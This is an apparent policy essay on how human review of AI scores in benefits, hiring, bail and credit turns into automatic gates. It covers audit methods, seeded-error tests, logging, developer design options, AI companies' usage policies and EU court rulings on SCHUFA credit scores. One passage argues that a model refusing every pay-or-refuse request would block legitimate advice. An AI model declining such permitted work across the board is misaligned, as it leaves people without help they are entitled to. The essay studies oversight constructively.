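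*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate isn't proof of good review either. In a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. Overrides by parole officers could be more valuable. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that reoffending consistently fell when officers moved a parolee to stricter supervision than the score recommended.

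An auditor can check what the overridden cases have in common. Virginia's score added 13 points for being under 30, more than the nine it added for five or more past spells in prison or jail. Judges often departed from the score to spare young defendants. Full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of under-23s by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so this is good evidence that they were still exercising judgement. In the courts that responded most to the score, however, judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

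A more direct test is to hide the output from reviewers in some cases. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, describe a hiring experiment in which recruiters rejected about 30% of the candidates an algorithm had approved when they could not see its verdicts, but accepted nearly all of those candidates when they could. This test measures how much the output changes decisions. The deployer still has to find out whether it improves them, since the algorithm may have been right about those candidates. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment that compared child protection cases with and without a tool available. Workers were also encouraged to write the tool's score in their notes, which helps show whether they had looked at it.

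Time per case is easy to measure if the software records when a reviewer opens a file and when they decide, but short times need to be compared with those from before the tool arrived, because reviewers may already have been quick. Cowgill and Tucker cite studies in which recruiters spent 16 seconds or less on each CV and bail hearings lasted two or three minutes. Recorded time can also overstate care, since a caseworker may leave a file open while doing something else. An auditor can learn more by checking whether reviewers spend longer on a sixty-page file than on a two-page one, and whether they open the documents that contradict the score.

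Similarly, an auditor who can predict most decisions from a few facts hasn't shown that software made them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research from 2001 in which a few cues, considered in a fixed order, accounted for the bail decisions of British courts.

Some deployers ask staff for a reason only when they disagree with the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. An auditor would learn more from finding that a caseworker had pasted the same sentence into 200 agreements than from the override rate. The auditor should also check that an override works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a system can record a reviewer's rejection without blocking the action. Similarly, the agency's "pay" button might add a note to the file without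 restarting the payment.

### Seeded errors

In a *seeded-error test*, a deployer plants known errors among the cases its reviewers check, as researchers did in the experiments on automation bias. Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports on the US aviation regulator's introduction of threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The machine records whether the screener spots each one and gives immediate feedback.

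These records can reveal problems that a written procedure would not show. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster and faster. A benefits agency could use seeded errors in the same way to learn whether its caseworkers catch fewer mistakes late in the day or when the queue is long.

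How well the test works depends on how realistic and representative its seeded errors are. In 2000 the regulator planned to check whether its fictional threats were as realistic as real ones (Monichetti and Snyder, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*). If a seeded claim has an absurd score or a strange layout, staff will recognize it as a test without noticing the error itself. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative library of images and pooled data, because some items are much harder to see than others.

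In any office, the test results are better for judging the process than for disciplining one caseworker, because each caseworker sees so few tests. If ten caseworkers each handle 300 claims a week and one claim in 50 is a test, each will see 24 tests in four weeks. A caseworker who catches 12 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate from 31% to 69%. For the whole office, 120 catches out of 240 would narrow that range to 44% to 56%.

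Seeding also affects the result by making staff more alert. People miss rare things more often, and real weapons are rare, so airports use projected images partly to keep screeners alert. An agency that tests its staff for one month may therefore get a better result than it would in an ordinary month. It should keep testing at a low rate, especially if the model is improving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising a capable system erodes the skills needed to supervise it.

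The agency should also test reviewers on similar files without any score. If they miss the error there too, the score is not the main cause, and they need training or better records. Giving reviewers some correct outputs as well shows how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. The agency can combine these results with the model's error rate to work out whether review reduces errors at all.

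Seeded errors must not affect what happens to a real person. The agency can copy closed claims whose true status it knows, change the identifying details and attach a wrong score. Its software must tag each copy in a way reviewers can't see, and block the payment and letter systems from acting on it. The agency must also keep the test claims out of the official statistics and the data used to train the next model. A hospital should use simulated patients, because a nurse might respond to a false alert on a real patient's chart by giving drugs before anyone could explain that the alert was a test.

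### What a developer can see from outside

A developer rarely has the scores, decisions and timings together, so it must rely on indirect signs. These include a fixed output format, such as a request that allows the model to answer only "approve" or "reject", a steady high volume of requests, and traffic at three in the morning. A very short delay between the model's answer and the next step is stronger evidence, but the developer can observe it only if that step also passes through its servers. If a model rejects a candidate and the customer's program requests a rejection email 50 milliseconds later, nobody read the answer first.

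Most of these signs show that software sent the request, not that it made the decision. The benefits agency might score 10,000 claims overnight so that caseworkers have the results in the morning, and a program needs a fixed format even to display a score on their screens. The traffic stays the same when the agency adds its rule at 0.80. An office where people press "stop" every four seconds would even look as if people were making the decisions.

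A developer that hosts the whole product has better evidence. If a recruitment platform lets employers automatically reject every applicant who scores below 6, it stores that rule in its own configuration files and can count the customers who have switched it on. It can also count how often a customer's staff open the page that explains a score. If they used to open that page for 70% of flagged cases and now open it for 3%, the customer has probably stopped reviewing flagged cases, though staff may be reviewing them on another screen.

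Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 used traffic to classify automated use. It found that about 77% of business use through the company's programming interface was automation, meaning that the customer hands over a whole task, compared with about half of use in its chat app. These categories don't identify gates. A program that drafts marketing emails counts as automation, although drafting an email isn't a gate, while a person who asks a chatbot whether to cancel a grant and then does whatever it answers might not be counted.

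Privacy rules and contracts limit what a developer can monitor. A customer may have paid for the developer to keep no copies of its requests, or the contract may let the developer use logs only for billing and security. The timing and volume of requests reveal less about individuals than the content does, but also less about what the customer does with the answers. Resellers and cloud platforms can combine hundreds of deployers into one stream of traffic, so the developer may not know that a benefits agency is among them. If the customer runs the model on its own computers, the developer gets no usage data.

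### A minimum log

A deployer could support all the tests on its own records with a fairly short log.

| What to record for each case | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact output, including for cases below the cut-off | To measure the jump |
| The model version, prompt and cut-off in force | To separate changes in the tool from changes in staff behaviour |
| What the reviewer saw: a score, a label, a preselected choice or nothing | To measure the effect of a recommendation |
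| When the reviewer opened the file, what they read and when they decided | To check that they had time to review it |
| The reviewer's decision and reason, whether they agreed or not | To audit both overrides and agreements |
| The final action, and whether a person or software triggered it | To find automatic decisions and overrides that had no effect |
| Any later appeal, audit or correction | To estimate error rates |
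| Whether the case was a test | To keep seeded errors away from real people and statistics |

The final action is easy to leave out because it often happens in another system. The benefits agency's model log might record every score while only the payment system shows that a claimant lost their income, so the two need a shared case number.

The agency should also start the log before staff see any scores. Stevenson and Doleac had no risk scores for people sentenced before Virginia adopted the tool, so they had to estimate them from other records. An agency can avoid this by running the model for a few months and storing its scores without showing them to staff, who decide as usual. The agency also needs a dated list of changes to its rules and staffing targets. Virginia's sentencing commission had recorded every change to its sentencing guidelines in detail since at least 1995, so the researchers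 could check whether another reform could explain their results.

An auditor should find out why entries are missing from the log. In Virginia, only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible for the first score had one on file, partly because of how the researchers defined eligibility. Court staff also seemed to skip the form in some cases, more often when the prosecutor had already agreed to a sentence. If the benefits agency's log has no opening time for most claims above 0.80, the auditor should ask whether the software failed to record it or nobody opened the files.

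## What can a developer do to discourage or prevent it?

A log helps an auditor find an existing gate. A developer can also make gates harder to build by changing what the product returns, how its screens work, which settings it offers and what the contract allows.

None of these measures guarantees real review. The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts Sterz and colleagues' (2024) four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the job, such as wanting the decision to be fair. A developer can build the override button and display the evidence, but authority and intentions depend mostly on the deployer.

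The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. A better interface is unlikely to make staff catch errors that their employer doesn't mind.

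### Leaving out the verdict

A threshold needs a score and a software rule needs at least a label, so a developer can make both harder to set up by returning neither. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large research conference, did this with AI reviews of the papers submitted for 2026. Every paper that reached full review received one AI review, clearly marked as such, and at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score and no recommendation to accept or reject.

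When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, its listed measures for preserving human decision-making included the absence of numerical ratings, along with a ban on automated acceptance or rejection. AAAI therefore seems to have left out ratings to keep them from deciding acceptance. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), authors could also rebut the AI review, and human reviewers would read the rebuttal.

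*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each. Among the committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The respondents seem to have treated the AI reviews as advice, but the survey can't show that leaving out the ratings was the reason. They were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and no comparison group received ratings.

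A developer can test a product that gives no score. For example, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers and used another model to check whether AI-written reviews mentioned them. The AAAI system's reviews mentioned 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for reviews from a single prompt to the same kind of model.

Anyone who wants a rating can still paste the review into a chatbot and ask for a number from 1 to 10. Rules alone may not stop them. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2026 Nature report that more than half of researchers use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

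### Evidence without a recommendation

Staff often want help with a particular case, and a developer can give them evidence without a conclusion. In *hypothesis-driven* support, the person considers possible answers and the tool shows the evidence for and against each. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this with ordinary recommendations in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, for ten rounds with feedback and ten without. The AI's help came from prepared GPT-4 outputs, 70% of which were right.

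The researchers measured the criterion c from signal detection theory, which is lower when people need less evidence to say yes.

| What participants saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other answers | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, but no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

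Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the mix of errors was different, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. Participants without AI were cautious, with a c of about 1.16. Suppose they could tell cases with the theme from cases without it moderately well, with a d′ of 1.5. They would then wrongly say yes in 2.8% of cases where the theme was absent and find 34% of the real themes. With a recommendation and an explanation, those figures would rise to 5.8% and 47%.

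Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a yes. The extra detections may be worth the extra false alarms if the claim then goes to review, but if the payment stops, twice as many honest claimants lose their income. Tools for exploring other answers did not cancel the effect of a recommendation, which suggests that a developer has to remove the recommendation itself.

The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the effect on caseworkers could be larger or smaller. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but this knowledge made no difference to their criterion.

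Weighing evidence also takes time. Participants without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. If casework slowed in the same proportion, a caseworker who now handles 60 claims a day would handle about 36. A manager who wanted the speed back could ask the developer for a one-line summary at the top of the screen, and caseworkers would soon treat that line as the recommendation.

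### Ranges, sets and abstentions

A developer could return a range, such as a 60% to 90% chance of fraud, instead of one number. This reminds a caseworker that the estimate is uncertain, but a program can take the midpoint.

Another option is to return every answer that the model can't rule out, which for a benefit claim would be "honest", "fraudulent" or both. Some methods can guarantee that this set will contain the right answer for, say, at least 90% of claims. But if 2% of claims are fraudulent, a product that always returned "honest" would meet that guarantee and find no fraud. The guarantee is useful only if it holds separately for honest and fraudulent claims. Even then, a deployer can write a rule to refuse every claim for which "fraudulent" is the only answer left.

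The product can also withhold its prediction in doubtful cases. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have read a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, so the product should show a message telling staff what to check. A deployer's software could similarly treat an empty field as a low score. To prevent this, the developer could make the product return an error that holds the case until someone opens it.

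These measures conflict with the EDPS's recommendation that systems show confidence scores so that staff can judge how far to rely on an output. The score would help a careful caseworker, but it also makes an automatic threshold possible. The developer could show the score on the caseworker's screen and leave it out of the data sent to other software. That would prevent casual automation, but a contractor could still write a program to read the score from the screen.

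### Asking for the person's judgement first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. A common version asks people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, but that people disliked the ones that worked best.

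Newer results are less encouraging. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared both orders in two medical studies, using simulated AI systems of known accuracy.

| | Knee scans, 14 radiologists | Heart traces, 44 participants |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% |
| Person judges first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% |
| Person sees the AI's answer from the start | 84% | 82% |

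The radiologists who judged first gained almost nothing from an AI that was more accurate than they were. They may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had already committed to. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so judging first may still have protected people from bad advice. But a developer that imposes this step on every customer could make decisions worse overall.

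The step also records what the person thought before seeing the output. An auditor can compare this first decision with the final one to see how often the output changed it. The EDPS suggests the step for this purpose in work that isn't urgent. Hurried staff can evade it by entering "pay" for every claim, looking at the score and then changing the answer. The log would then show the same first decision on every file, probably entered within a second or two of opening it.

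Cabitza and colleagues also simulated an arrangement in which neither reader sees the AI's answer. One person judges the case. If the AI agrees, that decision stands. If it disagrees, a second person judges the case independently, and the second judgement is final. Let H be the share of cases that a person gets right and A the share that the AI gets right. If their errors are independent, the share of correct decisions is

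HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is right and the second person corrects the first, and where the first person is right and the second confirms it. Subtracting H, the accuracy of one person alone, leaves

H(1 − H)(2A − 1)

This is positive whenever A is above one half. Even an AI that is less accurate than the staff can help, because it directs second opinions to the cases where the first is more likely to be wrong. For the knee scans, the formula and the simulation with the radiologists' actual judgements both gave 87%. Since the AI and the first reader disagreed on 32% of cases, the arrangement would need about a third more readings.

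It reached only 63% on the heart traces because the readers were weak. In a study of endoscopy videos, the formula predicted 89% but the simulation gave 85%, perhaps because different people found the same cases hard. Still, neither reader sees the AI's score, so neither can defer to it. In Skitka's experiment, where both crew members saw the same advice, having a second member made no difference. An understaffed agency could defeat the arrangement by showing the first reader the AI's answer, because a second reading happens only if that reader disagrees with the AI.

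### Full review of a random share

A developer that runs the workflow can also pick cases at random for full review, with the output hidden from the reviewer. The benefits agency might do this for 5% of the claims it is about to refuse. At the lower cut-off in the worked example, that would be 57 of 1,140 flagged claims, and caseworkers would find about 49 of them honest. The sample is too small to measure the error rate precisely, but it is enough to show that most of the refusals are wrong.

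Many organisations sample decisions for review after those decisions have taken effect. The EDPS points out that some people will then have suffered harm before anyone reviews their case, and that those outside the sample may get no correction. If the agency reviews the sample before it stops payments, it solves only the first problem. To help claimants outside the sample, it also has to act on what it finds, for example by suspending the rule if more than an agreed share of the sampled refusals are wrong. The developer should choose the cases itself, because a deployer could leave out the awkward ones.

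### Settings that separate review from refusal

A developer that hosts the product controls its settings and can choose them so that nobody creates a gate by accident. The argument for the settings below is based on the arithmetic of thresholds and the history of defaults such as Rekognition's 80%, neither of which shows how customers would respond to these settings.

If there is no default cut-off, customers have to choose one before the product flags anything. Many would type 0.5 or another round number, so the screen should help them choose. It could ask what will happen to a flagged case and how bad each kind of mistake would be, then calculate the cut-off from the answers. If the benefits agency later changed "review" to "refuse", the software would discard the old cut-off and ask about the harm to a claimant who wrongly loses a payment.

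A manager who has already decided on a threshold of 0.80 could still enter whatever costs produce it, but those costs would be recorded under a name, and an auditor could dispute them.

The developer could provide separate settings for review and refusal, such as the 0.05 and 0.95 calculated earlier, so that a single number doesn't trigger both. It could also leave automatic refusal off until customers have tested it on their own cases.

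Cut-offs could also expire when the developer updates the model. High-scoring claims would then go to caseworkers until someone had checked that the new scores meant the same as the old ones. When a cut-off expires, the software must not refuse everyone or silently switch off a safety alert. Monthly updates would make the checks tedious, and managers would start to click "renew" without looking. The developer could prevent this by letting customers keep one version for a fixed period. AAAI similarly promised not to update its review system during a reviewing cycle.

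The benefits agency could bypass all these settings because its rule was in its own case-management system. Even if the developer sent that system only the words "review suggested", a contractor could program it to stop payment on every claim with that label. These settings are therefore better at preventing careless gates than deliberate ones.

### What usage policies forbid

Once the output leaves the product, a developer has to rely mainly on its contract. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict automated decisions about people in areas such as employment, insurance and housing.

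Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and, according to the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses. The *Usage policy update* for the previous version had applied those requirements only to output that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, such as ranking job candidates, denying a loan or suspending a public benefit. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved, which would make a gate easier to notice.

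OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions made "without human supervision" in high-risk domains if they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights".

| | What the person must do | Main exceptions |
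|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person "must meaningfully review" the recommendation and have authority to change it | Some wholly favourable decisions; fixed rules that involve no judgement by the model |
| OpenAI | "Human review" | Case-by-case approval for particular partners |
| Google | "Human supervision" | Some educational, artistic or scientific uses; substantial public benefit |

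A caseworker who presses "stop" every four seconds might satisfy the wording of OpenAI's or Google's policy, since neither defines how careful the person must be. That probably wouldn't count as meaningful review under Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI has also closed a gap in its *Usage policies*, which in November 2025 referred to high-stakes "decisions" and now refer to "actions". These include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. An agency that paused a payment would now find it harder to argue that the policies didn't apply because it hadn't yet decided anything. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* also bars people from using ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

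The benefits agency might argue that "stop payment at 0.80" falls under Anthropic's exception for fixed rules, and that the score is only internal analysis, which the policy also exempts. That would be a poor reading if the score came from Claude, Anthropic's model, because the score itself is a judgement about the claimant. For loans, the policy explicitly covers a credit score that someone uses to make the decision. Its entry on public benefits mentions eligibility, amounts, suspension and termination, but not scores. Anthropic could settle the matter by adding scores to that entry.

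The exception for favourable decisions is easier to defend, since an automatic payment does the claimant no harm. Anthropic lets customers pay an insurance claim or continue a public benefit without prior review, but they can't approve a reduced amount without that review. In policing and criminal justice, Anthropic prohibits using its products even to suggest decisions, so no permitted advice could become an automatic decision.

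Less is known about enforcement than about the rules. Anthropic monitors use and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer. OpenAI can withdraw access or impose other penalties, and customers can appeal. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated detection and human review. These statements describe what the companies can do but give no figures for how often they have acted against automated decisions. Such decisions are hard to detect because traffic rarely shows what a customer does with the answers. The policies probably mostly affect customers who read them and want to comply.

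### When software asks a model for a verdict

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, said that output for another program generally needs a specific format with no surrounding text. This keeps software from breaking, but it removes caveats that a caseworker might have read. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to be transparent about its confidence. It also says that in autonomous work, pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

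Neither instruction settles what a model should do when it is given a benefit claim and told to answer "pay" or "refuse". The answer becomes an action only in the agency's payment system, which the model may not have access to. The request could look the same if a caseworker were going to read the answer alongside the file. A model that declined every such request would therefore block real advice as well as automatic decisions.

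A better option would be for the developer to recommend a third answer, "needs review", for any format that asks for a verdict on a person. This would need testing, since Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably decline to choose. A deployer could still program its system to treat "needs review" as "refuse", but someone would have to write that rule deliberately.

### Homemade scores and empty rituals

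A determined user can rebuild whatever a developer leaves out. If the developer withholds a score, the user can have a language model turn a page of evidence into one for a few cents. That score may be worse than the one withheld, because nobody has calibrated it and it may vary as much as the scores Talenteria gave to identical CVs.

This is a good argument against withholding scores from everyone. An agency with 10,000 claims and time for 300 reviews has to rank the claims, and a calibrated probability will serve claimants better than an improvised one. Leaving out the score makes more sense where people will read every case anyway, as reviewers at a conference are supposed to. Leaving it out also helps prevent gates that nobody planned. In the invented agency, a contractor needed only an afternoon to add a rule because the score already existed. If the contractor had needed to create a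 score first, someone might have asked who would test it.

The other objection is that extra steps are only a formality, as the word "Verify" was in Skitka's experiment. Developers can also use review as an excuse for a weak product. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments, assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

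A developer can test whether a review step helps by planting errors and comparing how many caseworkers catch with and without the step. If they catch 12 of 40 without it and 13 with it, the step is probably wasting their time. If they catch 25 with it, the step is worth keeping, as long as they don't also overturn many more correct outputs. The result applies only to the office that ran the test, because caseworkers with the same screen and twice the workload might go back to approving everything.

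### Declaring the gate

An agency that can't afford real review could admit that software makes the decision. Openly automated decisions can be better for claimants than human review in name only, as long as the agency validates the cut-off as an automatic decision rule. It would have to test the exact cut-off on its own recent claims, count claimants' losses as well as its own, and compare error rates between groups. It would also have to keep paying a random sample of the claims it would otherwise refuse, and investigate them.

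The agency would also need to say in each refusal letter that the decision was automatic, give the reason for it and offer an appeal. The EDPS recommends clear ways to appeal and wants deployers to use complaints to correct the system. The person who hears the appeal should read the file before seeing the score, and should be able to restart the payment at once. Appeals can't be the only check, because many people never appeal, as the families in the nH Predict lawsuit alleged.

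The EDPS also describes a proposal by Laux (2023) that organisations justify such systems in detailed reports, publish tests of their human oversight and disclose whether that oversight is genuine or symbolic. A deployer that has to publish how often its reviewers catch errors has a reason to improve the review or stop claiming that it works.

The usage policies make this kind of honesty risky. If the agency used Claude and declared that it refused claims automatically, it would be admitting a breach of Anthropic's rules. An agency whose caseworkers approved every refusal in four seconds would break the same rules but look compliant to outsiders.

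Developers could reduce this incentive through the exceptions they already allow. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners after reviewing their safeguards, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for some government customers. Either company could base approval of automatic refusals on the agency's test results, appeal procedure and regular error reports. The benefits agency in the worked example would fail at both cut-offs, because most of the claimants it refused would be honest. It could still get approval to pay low-scoring claims automatically, and Anthropic's policy would not require approval for this.

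## When does the law treat advice as a decision?

Under European Union law, the benefits agency would get little protection from keeping the phrase "for caseworker review" in its product guide after caseworkers had stopped reviewing anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

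A rule that stops a claimant's payment at 0.80 clearly falls under Article 22. It is harder to say whether the article covers a company that only calculates a score and leaves someone else to act on it. The EU's highest court first interpreted the article in a case about such a company.

### A score of 85.96%

In July 2018 a woman applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of the German lender TeamBank. The credit agency SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%. PPC Land reports that TeamBank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. When the woman asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it described its method in broad terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

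The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in 2020. She took the regulator to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the client "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble mentions that a decision may include a "measure", so the judges read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the credit agency SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The remaining question was whether a score significantly affects anyone before a bank acts on it. The CJEU concluded that it did, because the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to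 a refusal "in almost all cases".

The judges also wanted the applicant to be able to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her one. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because lenders generally don't know how the agency arrived at a score.

The ruling affected whether scores are lawful as well as how they must be explained, because a score that counts as an automated decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Germany had a law on the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law authorised SCHUFA to produce them.

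The CJEU ruled that a credit score is a decision when a bank relies heavily on it. The court took that reliance as given in the question it answered, and national courts had to establish whether it existed in each case.

### A duty that depends on the client

The scorer has a problem, because whether it has made an automated decision depends on how its customer uses the score. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone who scores below 90%, and the other has an analyst who weighs the score against the applicant's savings and income. SCHUFA has made an automated decision in the first case but not in the second, even though it did the same calculation.

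Nathan Genicot raises this objection in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, so a credit agency would have to know in advance how each client will use a score. Lenders, employers and insurers all use credit scores, and the agency can't foresee every use. Genicot suggests that courts could treat all credit agency scores as decisions. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act is a possible model. It requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

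The objection is weakest when the scorer knows its client well. SCHUFA, for example, had built a special scorecard for TeamBank and could have asked how the bank used it. The objection is much stronger for the developer of a general-purpose language model, who may see only requests from a reseller.

Genicot's solution also has a drawback. If every score were a decision, Article 22 would restrict scores that staff weigh carefully as well as those they follow automatically. A scorer would need a legal basis for an automated decision even when its client used the score as advice. A separate duty to explain scores, like the American one, would inform people without treating advice as a decision.

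### Rulings in Wiesbaden and Vienna

The case then returned to Wiesbaden. On 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the refused loan, the court ruled that TeamBank had relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply.

TeamBank had argued that the score was one factor among many, along with income and existing debts. But it requested the score for every application, and the score influenced several stages of the process. According to PPC Land, the court also reasoned that a lender orders a special scorecard because standard scores don't predict its customers' defaults well enough, so the special score must carry substantial weight. That inference is reasonable, but a lender can pay for a better score and still weigh it against other evidence. The share of applicants with scores around 85.96% that TeamBank accepted would have been more informative about the score's weight.

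The court also had to decide what SCHUFA should explain. The CJEU had given guidance in February 2025, in a case that began when a mobile phone provider refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had also relied on business secrecy (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The CJEU ruled that a scorer does not have to disclose a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, but the person must be able to understand which of their data the scorer used and how.

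The Wiesbaden court applied this in detail. SCHUFA had to identify the data behind the woman's score, rank them by influence and explain how changing them would have altered the result. It also had to explain why TeamBank's scorecard classed 85.96% as "significantly increased to high risk". If the score is read as a chance of repayment, about one borrower in seven would default. That is a high rate for a lender, but someone who sees a score of 86% may not realize it.

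The Austrian data protection authority had applied the CJEU's reasoning two months earlier, in a case about a customer's online application to Unsere Wasserkraft, an electricity supplier that used a risk score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to datenschutz notizen, the supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement.

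The campaign group noyb had brought the complaint. In *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, it accused the agency and its clients of each leaving individual review to the other. The authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), dealt with the agency and the supplier in one decision. It prohibited KSV1870 from scoring this customer for automated decisions without consent. It also reprimanded both companies for a lack of transparency and told them to explain their decisions, according to noyb (2025).

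The one-minute rejection made this case unusually easy. If an employee had opened the application and pressed "reject" a few minutes later, the authority would have needed to know what the employee read.

### Who must prove that the client relied on the score?

An applicant normally sees only the refusal, while the bank knows how it used the score and SCHUFA knows how the score was calculated. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed, after the CJEU's ruling, about how much the applicant had to prove. The regional court in Leipzig thought it was enough to show an abstract risk that SCHUFA's clients would rely on the score. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed reliance because of SCHUFA's central role in the credit market, let SCHUFA try to disprove it, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher regional courts wanted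 specific evidence that the score had determined the particular refusal.

Under the Nuremberg court's approach in OLG Nürnberg (2025), a score is not a decision if the client receives it as one criterion among several and has real room to depart from it. This test could miss cases where clients are free to depart from the score but in practice almost always follow it. The CJEU had instead relied on how often low scores led to refusals.

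Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also required proof of an actual decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court found that a poor score could lead the company's software to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. But the lower court had not established whether the company had refused this man anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in June 2026 because a possible effect alone did not entitle him to an explanation.

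Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question on 21 October 2026. In the lead case, a man had asked SCHUFA for his data in 2023. SCHUFA sent him a letter with a table of the scores for him that it had given to companies over the previous twelve months. In response to enquiries from the same bank, SCHUFA had put the probability that he would meet his obligations at between 2.13% and 22.43%, and it did not explain the variation in the letter. A higher court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the most influential criteria.

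The Federal Court set aside that order and three similar ones, and returned all four cases to Dresden. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that the Dresden court was wrong to treat the score's actual effect as irrelevant. Calculating the score counts as a decision under Article 22 only if a company then relies on it heavily in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA also calculates a "basic score", which it says it shows only to the person concerned. If that is true, the basic score is not an automated decision, because no company acts on it.

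The applicant has to prove reliance, but the court made this much easier than the stricter regional courts had. The applicant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that presumption. The judges reasoned that people could not otherwise use their right to an explanation, since no single party has all the information.

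Some had argued that banks were unlikely to rely heavily on SCHUFA's score because they have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges were not persuaded, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A bank that looks up every applicant's score will have a score on file for every refusal, including those where it refused because the applicant had no income. To disprove the presumption, SCHUFA would need evidence from the bank. If the bank had lent to 600 of the last 1,000 applicants with similar scores, the score probably did not determine the result by itself. SCHUFA would have difficulty disproving the presumption if the bank had lent to only three of them. Credit agencies therefore have a new reason to require clients to keep the kind of log an auditor would want.

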